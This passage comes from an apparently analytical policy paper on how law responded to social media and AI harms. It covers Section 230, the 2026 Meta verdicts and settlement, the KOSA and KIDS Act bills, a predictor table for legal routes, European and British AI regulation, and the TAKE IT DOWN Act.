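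The text did not require such a broad reading, and Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that courts had gone too far. But most other courts had followed *Zeran* and extended it well beyond defamation. In 2008, the Fifth Circuit dismissed a negligence suit against MySpace by the family of a 14-year-old girl who was assaulted by a man she met through the site. The family argued that MySpace should have checked users' ages, but the court treated this as a complaint about publishing users' messages. In 2019, the Second Circuit dismissed a man's suit against the dating app Grindr, although he framed his claim as one about defective design. His former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the app to send hundreds of strangers to the man's home and workplace.

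Tort suits led the response to railroads, but the immunity kept them from doing the same for social media, even though negligence law was broad enough to cover both. For a forecaster, checking whether another statute blocks a claim is therefore as important as checking whether an existing law fits the harm. The immunity also kept judges from working out, case by case, how much care a platform owes its users, so there was very little case law to apply when the immunity weakened.

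### What regulators and Congress did instead

Section 230 shields companies from liability for other people's content, so the government focused on what companies did themselves, especially with personal data. In June 1998 the FTC reported to Congress that 89 percent of the 212 children's websites it examined collected personal information from children, while only 23 percent told them to ask a parent first. Four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) as part of a large spending bill.

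COPPA requires a website to notify parents and get their consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and to any other site that actually knows a user is under 13. Congress left the details to the FTC, which extended "personal information" to photographs and tracking identifiers in 2013 and to biometric data in 2025. Neither change needed a new statute, much as Regulation B allowed new scoring methods without one. But COPPA has two gaps that the FTC can't fill. A general-audience platform has a reason not to find out how old its users are, and the law doesn't limit what a platform shows children or how long it keeps them watching.

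For adults, the main privacy law was the FTC's general duty to police deceptive and unfair practices. In the late 1990s the agency began suing companies that broke their own privacy promises, which it called deceptive, and it later added practices it considered unfair even where the company had promised nothing. Section 230 was seldom an obstacle, because a company's privacy policy is its own statement. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) found that almost all these cases had settled, leaving hardly any judicial decisions after more than 15 years. Privacy lawyers still studied the settlements as if they were precedents and used them to advise clients. So a settlement can spread a new reading of an old law, provided the same agency is likely to bring the next case.

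This "common law" had a serious weakness. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general duty, only for breaking an earlier order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2011 without paying a fine, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. A company that harmed users without deceiving them or mishandling their data had less to fear.

Congress has narrowed Section 230 itself only once. Backpage, a classified advertising site, carried many advertisements for sex, some of them for trafficked children. In 2016, the First Circuit held that the section barred three victims from suing the site, and the judges suggested that any remedy should come from Congress. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs that the person advertised was a child. In early 2018, Congress passed a statute usually called FOSTA, by 388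 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. It exposed platforms to some civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website to promote prostitution.

FOSTA met the conditions that the Ledbetter and Do Not Call overrides suggest. A court had identified the gap, Backpage had few defenders, and the main internet trade association had dropped its opposition after Congress narrowed the bill. But prosecutors made little use of it. The FBI had seized Backpage five days before the president signed the bill, using federal criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. By March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the new crime, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. They told the auditors they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. Meanwhile, the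 market had scattered, partly to sites overseas, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. Craigslist closed its personal ads, and many sex workers said they had lost a safer way to screen clients.

Victims also had difficulty winning civil suits. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that they must show that the website itself broke the federal trafficking law, so carelessness about what users posted was not enough. A forecaster would count FOSTA as a new statute, but would need to forecast separately whether victims would get a remedy.

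### How design claims got past the immunity

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles per hour. One of them had been using Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed the user's speed. Many users believed the app rewarded anyone who reached 100. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

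The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), explaining that the section applies only if the claim treats the company as a publisher of someone else's information. The parents' claim relied on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product and did not depend on anyone having sent the picture. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without monitoring or deleting anything users posted.

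*Lemmon* was an easy case because Snap had built the filter itself. Design is harder to separate from content when the complaint is about a recommendation algorithm, because the harm also depends on the videos it recommends. Appeals courts disagree about how Section 230 applies to these algorithms. The Third Circuit ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from a suit over the death of a 10-year-old girl who attempted a "Blackout Challenge" it had shown her. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the Charleston church gunman. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2023 without interpreting Section 230.

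Thousands of families, school districts and state attorneys general have used the design theory to sue over compulsive use by children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits in Oakland, examined the apps feature by feature and in 2023 let claims proceed over weak age checks and parental controls but not over endless feeds. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that an app is not a conventional product, but let the plaintiffs argue ordinary negligence. By the test for reinterpretation used here, existing law applied to this harm by the end of 2023, more than two years before any jury decided a case.

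### The trials and settlements of 2026

The first results came a day apart. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law and harmed children's mental health (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). The verdict was for $375 million (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

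In Los Angeles, the plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had worsened her depression and anxiety. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and avoided blaming particular videos. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation. It added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

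| Case | Existing law used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta | State consumer protection law | $375 million verdict, March 24 |
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube | Negligence | $6 million verdict, March 25, on appeal |
| Kentucky school district v. four platforms | Negligence and public nuisance | $27 million settlement before a June trial |
| State attorneys general v. Meta | State consumer protection laws and COPPA | Settlement of up to $17 billion, August 26 |

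Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) points out that the Los Angeles award was tiny for companies that each spend over $100 billion a year on capital projects, but the case was a test for thousands of others. The award is not final. Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts. Section 230 is likely to be a central argument, because jurors had to separate the harm done by autoplay from the harm done by the videos it played.

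The attorneys general had a stronger position than the families because they didn't have to prove what had caused one person's depression, and much of their case was about what Meta had told the public. Four states were to try their consumer protection claims first, together with the COPPA claims of all 29 states in the case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled in June that Meta failed to give parents the notices COPPA requires, but a jury still had to decide whether the act covered the company (Daily Journal, *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports that Kentucky alone wanted $40 billion in penalties.

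Meta tried to stop the trial with an immediate appeal based on Section 230. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses on this defense early must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal. The digital rights group EFF thinks this is wrong, since the section states that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, and the cost of a trial can itself discourage a platform from hosting speech. The ruling did not decide which features Section 230 protects, but it made the defense less valuable, because much of the benefit of an immunity is avoiding the trial.

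Opening statements were on August 18, and Meta settled eight days later. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which needed the court's approval. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift, and would no longer see like counts. An independent auditor would check compliance. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit would fall to one hour. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

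These terms resemble a statute on teenage social media use, and they go further than a court might have. In her 2023 ruling on the personal injury suits, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred complaints about missing default time limits and overnight blocks, but a company can agree in a settlement to terms that no plaintiff could have won in court. However, the settlement binds only Meta, and the public had no formal part in writing it.

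Meta and Snap faced another jury in October (Euronews, *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*, 2026), and a Tucson school district's case is due for trial in January 2027 (Daily Journal, *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*). Some plaintiffs lose or withdraw. A Los Angeles trial planned for July never took place because the plaintiff dropped the remaining claim against Meta days beforehand (Curry, *Why Meta Escaped a Landmark Social Media Lawsuit*, 2026).

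### State laws and the First Amendment

State legislatures moved faster than Congress, but NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged many of their laws under the First Amendment. Federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025 that required parents' consent before minors could open accounts, and blocked California's 2022 law on designing services for children. The main objection is that such laws restrict what young people can read and say, and force adults to prove their age.

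States have won some court rulings. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification and parental consent law while a challenge to it continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The next month, the Ninth Circuit let most of a California law on addictive feeds take effect. Laws about particular features seem to survive more often than laws about who may have an account, though there are too few final rulings to be confident. A forecast needs separate probabilities for whether a state will pass a law and whether it will be able to enforce it.

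### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress had its focusing event in 2021, when the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. In February 2022, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package. Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, was one of the three who voted against it. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but House leaders never held a floor vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

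The House wrote its own bill in 2026. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, combined 12 proposals, including parental controls for AI chatbots. It left committee in March on a party-line vote, and the committee's leaders then made a deal that let states keep stricter laws. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill got only 11 more votes than it needed.

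| | House KIDS Act | Senate KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's duty | Adopt "reasonable policies" | Duty of care |
| Harms covered by that duty | Violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling, financial deception | A longer list that includes eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety |
| Progress in 2026 | Passed the House, June 29 | Approved by committee, August 5 |

Compulsive use and depression, the harms that Kaley's jury considered, are on the Senate's list but not the House's. The House bill instead requires controls that can limit features that encourage compulsive use. Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously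 in August.

Such lopsided votes have not produced a law, mainly because the two chambers have voted for different things. Nearly every legislator wants to be recorded as protecting children, and a senator could vote for a duty of care in 2024 knowing that the House might never take it up. Legislators disagree over the duty of care, the provision that would cost companies the most. Members in both chambers call it a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Free-speech groups oppose it along with the industry, because a platform that fears liability for a teenager's depression may remove lawful discussion of depression.

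Senate procedure makes this worse. Just before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but lets a single senator block the bill. Rand Paul, a Republican who had also voted no in 2024, objected. KOSA has 76 co-sponsors, more than enough to end a filibuster, so Paul can't defeat it on the floor. But getting past his objection would take days of floor time, and Senate leaders have less reason to spend them on a bill the House hasn't agreed to.

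The verdicts have also put supporters of strict rules in a better position if Congress passes nothing, so a weak federal law might now be worse for them than none. Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the House bill would help companies get cases like the New Mexico and California ones thrown out, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the House deal, replied that the bill sets a floor and leaves states free to impose a duty of care. His reply addresses the concern about state statutes better than the concern about tort suits, where a company could still argue that following the federal standard shows it was careful.

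Companies have more reason to want a federal law than they did before March, but mainly one that limits their liability, which KOSA's supporters refuse to offer. The White House wants preemption of some state AI laws in return, and Blackburn has been working with it on a package that would combine that preemption with KOSA. This would add a separate dispute and different opponents.

The two bills were still unreconciled when the session after the November election began. House and Senate staff had met during the autumn, and Representative Erin Houchin still hoped to add a ban on accounts for children under 16, which neither bill contained. Unfinished bills die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The deadline gives negotiators a reason to compromise, but they would have less to lose from failure than the negotiators of the 2003 credit-reporting law did, because no existing protection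 expires with the session.

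## Which features of a harm predict the legal route

The histories of credit scoring, telemarketing and social media include six harms whose first legal response is known. The table compares them on eight features that might have predicted that response, each assessed just before it came.

| Harm | Existing legal basis | Willing regulator | Sympathetic, identifiable victim | Focusing event | Organized opposition | Industry wants one national rule | Ruling or immunity blocks existing law | Partisan division | First national response | Lag in years |
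|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained credit refusals | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | New statute, 1970 | 2.6 |
| Lending bias | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | New statute, 1974 | 2.4 |
| Junk calls | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | New statute, 1991 | About 7 |
| Cloned voices on calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Reinterpretation, 2024 | 0.2 |
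| Children's data | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | New statute, 1998 | 0.3 |
| Addictive design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Reinterpretation, 2023 | About 2 |

"Partly" means a feature was weak or affected only some cases. State attorneys general count as regulators. The response listed is the first with national reach, which excludes earlier state statutes such as the telemarketing laws that over half the states had by 1991. The lag normally starts at the first hearing, inquiry or official report. For junk calls it starts in 1984, the baseline year in Congress's findings, and for addictive design it starts with Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021.

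### What separates the cases

Officials and courts reinterpreted existing law for the two harms it clearly covered, and Congress passed statutes for the other four, so an existing legal basis separates the six cases perfectly. Focusing events separate them just as well, but in an unexpected direction, since a sudden, widely reported event came before both reinterpretations and none of the statutes. Date also separates them, since all four statutes date from before 2000 and both reinterpretations from after 2020.

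The table can't show which of these features mattered, but comparisons within each history can, because they hold much more constant. In consumer credit, the duty to give reasons already covered refusals by machine-learning models, so that required no new law. Applicants had no legal right to their credit scores until two statutes created one. The 1991 telephone law covered cloned voices because they are "artificial," but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend the same law's autodialer definition to texts sent from a stored list. In social media, negligence law changed little in 25 years, but suits over platform design made little progress until courts narrowed Section 230 immunity. In all three histories, the outcome depended on whether usable law existed, regardless of whether there was a shocking event.

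Existing law can be reinterpreted to cover a harm only if its wording fits, someone is willing and allowed to bring a case, and no ruling or immunity blocks that case. A willing regulator made a difference only when it also had a legal basis. In 1998 the FTC was eager to protect children's data, but the general law it enforced mainly reached companies that broke their own promises. It took the problem to Congress, which passed a statute four months later.

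When existing law is blocked, the effect also depends on who opposes a new law. State courts had made defamation suits against credit bureaus very hard to win, and Congress responded with a statute. Congress passed another in 2018, when Section 230 protected Backpage and hardly anyone would defend the company. Section 230 also protected the large social media platforms, which have many defenders, and Congress has not passed a law on addictive design. Junk calls, the other harm for which a new law faced strong organized opposition, had the longest lag in the table.

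Three features do not distinguish the cases. Nearly every row has a sympathetic victim, which probably helps a harm get noticed but does little to predict who will respond. Industry demand for one national rule and partisan division have the same entry in every row, so these six cases cannot show whether either one predicts the route. Both tend to appear after there are laws on the subject. Companies wanted CAN-SPAM because states had already regulated spam, and the parties fought over the effects test in lending decades after they had agreed to ban discrimination.

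### The direction of each predictor

The next table restates the eight features as claims that later cases could disprove. Each claim compares harms that are otherwise alike over the same few years.

| If this feature is present | Reinterpretation is | A new federal statute is |
|---|---|---|
| Existing legal basis | More likely and quicker | Less likely, as long as victims get a remedy |
| Willing regulator | More likely, but only with a legal basis | More likely if the regulator asks Congress for a missing power |
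| Sympathetic, identifiable victim | More likely in court, because someone can sue | About as likely as before |
| Focusing event | Quicker, but not more likely | More likely only if a proposal is ready |
| Organized opposition | About as likely, but narrower after appeals | Less likely, or weaker |
| Industry demand for one national rule | About as likely as before | More likely, with preemption of state law |
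| Ruling or immunity that blocks existing law | Less likely | More likely only if the harm has few defenders |
| Partisan division | Easier for the next administration to undo | Less likely |

The claim about legal basis is the most important and the easiest to refute. It would be false if Congress legislated as often on harms that existing law covers well as on harms it doesn't cover. Some evidence from outside the table supports the claim about opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 after heavy industry opposition and signed a lighter one by the same senator a year later. The strict bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

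### Veto points in Europe and Britain

The American cases all went through the same Congress, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of veto points. Britain and the European Union have faced the same AI harms with different numbers of veto points. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants. An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote. Yet Britain has no general AI statute, while the EU has the broadest of the three jurisdictions, so the number of veto points does not by itself decide the route.

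The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. CSIS found that the EU's rules for the most capable models cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Two features from the table help explain this. The Commission had proposed the law in 2021, so legislators could revise a bill already under consideration when ChatGPT drew attention to generative AI. The demand for a single rule is also permanent in the EU, because a company selling across Europe could otherwise face 27 different laws.

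American judges are still deciding case by case whether an app counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles this for the EU by extending the law on defective products, which doesn't require proof of fault, to AI and other software. It also lets people recover damages for psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). The directive counts as a new statute because it names the technology, although it works by extending a general duty.

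An EU directive takes effect through national law, so each of the 27 member states can delay it. Member states must adopt the new liability rules by December 9, 2026, and the rules apply to products that go on the market after December 8, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A forecast about Europe therefore needs one date for the directive and a later one for the national law that an injured person can use.

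The Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims that depend on fault, where an injured person may be unable to show how an opaque system caused the damage. It would have let courts presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that legislators set the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act, then took it up again in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and in May a parliamentary committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October.

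The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, which is consistent with a veto point having blocked it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of European AI rules at a Paris summit, but adds that the proposal's prospects had been poor before then. The EU's product liability directive had probably hurt the proposal as well. It had already passed by 2025, with its own disclosure duties and presumptions in favor of claimants, so fewer victims would have depended on the proposal. That fits the claim that an existing legal basis makes a new statute less likely.

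### Data protection orders against chatbots

European regulators acted before any of these laws by applying existing data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal basis for using personal data and does not mention chatbots. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used it to suspend Replika, a companion chatbot, citing risks to children. The regulator later fined Replika's developer for lacking both a legal basis and an age check, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante also temporarily banned ChatGPT about four months after its launch, more than a year before the AI Act was adopted.

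OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by adding a privacy notice, an opt-out from having one's data used for training, and an age check to ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Ireland's regulator had a similar success in 2024, when it went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

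Formal penalties have fared worse. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds in March 2026. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases, and Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish company as that office nine months before the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the alleged violations can still go to the Irish regulator. When the court ruled, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

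These orders support the American pattern, since a broadly worded law and an eager regulator produced the fastest response. They also show that much depends on which regulator has the case. A forecaster would have needed to assess Italy's willingness to act separately from whether it would keep the right to do so.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The British government has left most AI to the laws and regulators that already cover its uses. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer, AI minister Kanishka Narayan lists data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply, and says the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use." Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But the 37 planned bills the government announced in May 2026 did not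 include an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

The government could probably have passed such a bill, so veto points can't explain this. One reason is that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. He said this to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and hopes for that agreement at a summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Another is that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. The table of predictors omits whether the government itself wants a law, which is easy to overlook in the United States,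 where so many bills have willing sponsors and fail anyway.

British ministers have legislated quickly when they wanted something specific. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services where users share content, such as social media. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explain that the Act leaves out a chatbot that only generates its own answers and has no sharing features. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, investigated X over sexualized images that Grok had made, but because of this gap it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

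Like the American autodialer definition, the Act defines services by how they work, so two chatbots that pose the same danger can be treated differently. The government sought new legislation rather than asking Ofcom to interpret the definition more broadly. On March 2, 2026, it proposed a clause letting ministers bring more AI services under the Act by regulation, and the clause became law 58 days later as part of the Crime and Policing Act. Ministers had not yet used the power in early December, so the gap in coverage remained. Even so, Congress has taken far longer over every AI chatbot bill it has considered.

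According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the Act also bans tools for making fake intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. Congress had set the same limit in the TAKE IT DOWN Act about a year earlier. The United States has more veto points than the UK, but it created this removal duty first because almost nobody wanted to block it.

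Veto points matter when a government wants a law and an organized group opposes it. They matter much less for a narrow law against conduct nobody defends, and not at all if the government doesn't want a law. If this is right, we should see Congress keep pace with Britain and the EU on narrow laws of that kind, but fall behind on broad duties that the industry resists.

British experience also supports the claim about missing duties. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that their biggest problem was a lack of resources, not of legal powers. The committee still called for an AI bill in September. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that regulators cannot test an AI system before release or keep a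 dangerous one off the market. The two accounts are compatible because existing law can handle a biased hiring tool once an employer uses it, but more funding would not let a regulator demand access to an unreleased model unless a statute provided for it.

Europe and Britain differ from the United States in more than their veto points, which limits the comparison. American AI companies are among the country's largest and can lobby at home. American courts have also blocked several state laws under the First Amendment, which European courts don't apply. Three governments are too few to separate these influences.

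### How much six cases can show

With only six cases, a feature can match the legal route by chance, a risk the focusing event column illustrates. If a feature's two "Yes" entries were placed at random among the six rows, they would fall on the two reinterpretations one time in 15. With eight independent features of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 42 percent. A perfect match in the table is therefore weak evidence by itself. The case for legal basis rests more on the comparisons within each history and on the European orders. These support the conclusion that a clear legal basis makes reinterpretation more likely, but nothing here shows by how much.

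The six cases are also famous, partly because the law eventually responded to them. Every case in the table ends in a response, so the table cannot show which features predict no response. Harms that get no response probably include the large-scale disinformation and system failures that had no clear counterpart in the court opinions Yu and Hutson studied. Anyone who took the six cases as typical would be too confident that the law will respond to a given harm. This bias matters less for predicting whether a statute or a reinterpretation will come first if there is a response.

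Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the entries depend on judgment and the outcomes are already known. The "Partly" entries for opposition to the credit and children's data laws are based largely on how easily those laws passed, which is close to circular. Entries for the first response can also be debatable. In August 1998, two months before Congress protected children's data, the FTC announced a settlement with the web host GeoCities over deceptive data collection, partly from children. Counting that case would make reinterpretation the first response in that row, and the match with legal basis would no longer be perfect. The table omits the case because the complaint was about false statements, not about collecting children's data without asking a parent, but another coder could reasonably disagree.

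Hindsight is most likely to distort the legal basis column. "Artificial voice" looks like an obvious fit for AI now that the FCC has said so. The autodialer definition looks like an obvious misfit since nine justices rejected it, but before 2021 the Ninth Circuit thought it did fit. The best protection is to base each entry only on documents written before the decision. The cloned voice entry passes that test, since 26 attorneys general had endorsed the reading by January 2024 and nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed it. The addictive design entry meets it less clearly. A careful lawyer in 2020 would have entered "Yes" for both a legal basis and an immunity blocking it, and would have predicted that the suits would fail. That prediction would have been sensible then but out of date within three years, so a forecaster has to update the entries as courts rule.

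Recent Supreme Court decisions make older agency behavior a poorer guide for forecasts. In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board based the effects test on committee reports. An agency would find a rule with that basis much harder to defend after *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*.

The change affects some entries more than others. Both recent reinterpretations in the table came after the major questions doctrine was named, and the one on addictive design did not rely on a federal agency's reading of a statute. State attorneys general and families brought the addictive design cases, mostly under state law. In the "willing regulator" column, a federal agency should now get less weight than it did in the 1970s, while a state attorney general should get about as much as before.

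Congress will not always act where agencies no longer can. The Supreme Court limited EPA's power over greenhouse gases from power plants in 2022, and Congress did not replace the authority the agency lost. Under the claim about blocked law, this is the expected result for a harm with powerful defenders.

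## Four AI harms whose legal route is already visible

Four AI harms that were not used to build the predictors already have a visible legal response: sexual deepfakes, chatbots that endanger minors, biased hiring software, and the copying of creative works to train models. The table covers the same eight features for each harm, assessed as of the start of 2023 for all but chatbots. Chatbots are assessed as of October 2024, when a mother filed the first widely reported suit over a child's death.

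| Feature | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and minors | Biased hiring tools | Copying for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal basis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willing regulator | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Sympathetic, identifiable victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Focusing event | No | Yes | No | No |
| Organized opposition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industry wants one national rule | No | Partly | No | No |
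| Ruling or immunity blocks existing law | Yes, for platforms | Partly | No | No |
| Partisan division | No | No | Yes | No |

These entries predict that Congress would pass a statute on sexual deepfakes, because victims could not use existing law against platforms and almost no one defended the images. For the other three harms, they predict that courts would apply existing law and that Congress would pass no statute by early December 2026. Hindsight may have influenced these entries, as with the six historical cases.

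### Sexual deepfakes

Most states passed laws on sexual deepfakes before or soon after Congress did. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counts 32 states with such laws by January 2025, 45 by July 2025 and 46 by January 2026. Many states, including California, extended their older laws on intimate images to cover deepfakes, while Louisiana wrote separate laws, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

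A state can punish the person who posts an image more easily than it can impose duties on the platform that hosts it. A 2024 California law on election deepfakes required large platforms to block or label deceptive content, but in August 2025 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble because Section 230 preempts it. A federal statute doesn't face preemption, so Congress was the safest source of a duty to remove images.

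Congress created that duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), reports that more than 100 organizations endorsed the act, including Microsoft. Senators had first considered bills mentioning deepfakes in 2018, about seven years before the act passed.

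The industry may support the Act partly because a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, calls that support shortsighted and predicts trouble for any service that hosts other people's content.

The Act's criminal ban took effect immediately, in May 2025. The first person convicted under it was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years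 in prison.

Most of that sentence probably comes from the older crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Strahler's harassment also began in December 2024, five months before the Act became law. As with FOSTA, prosecutors already had strong charges for the worst conduct. The new crime should matter more in cases where someone posts a fake image of an adult without stalking or threatening anyone.

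Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. That day the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they appeared to have no removal process. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, but it had apparently not sued any platform under the Act by early December. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the Act's criminal provisions, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

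The removal duty already raises a question of interpretation. The Act's criminal section covers "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal section mentions only the first, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service describes both this reading and the opposite one, which relies on the Act's definition of a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems better and fits the Act's purpose, but a court may have to decide.

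The predictors gave the right result for the TAKE IT DOWN Act but the wrong one for its companion, the DEFIANCE Act. That bill would let people sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake of them without their consent. It would also settle whether the 2022 federal right to sue covers AI images. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue.

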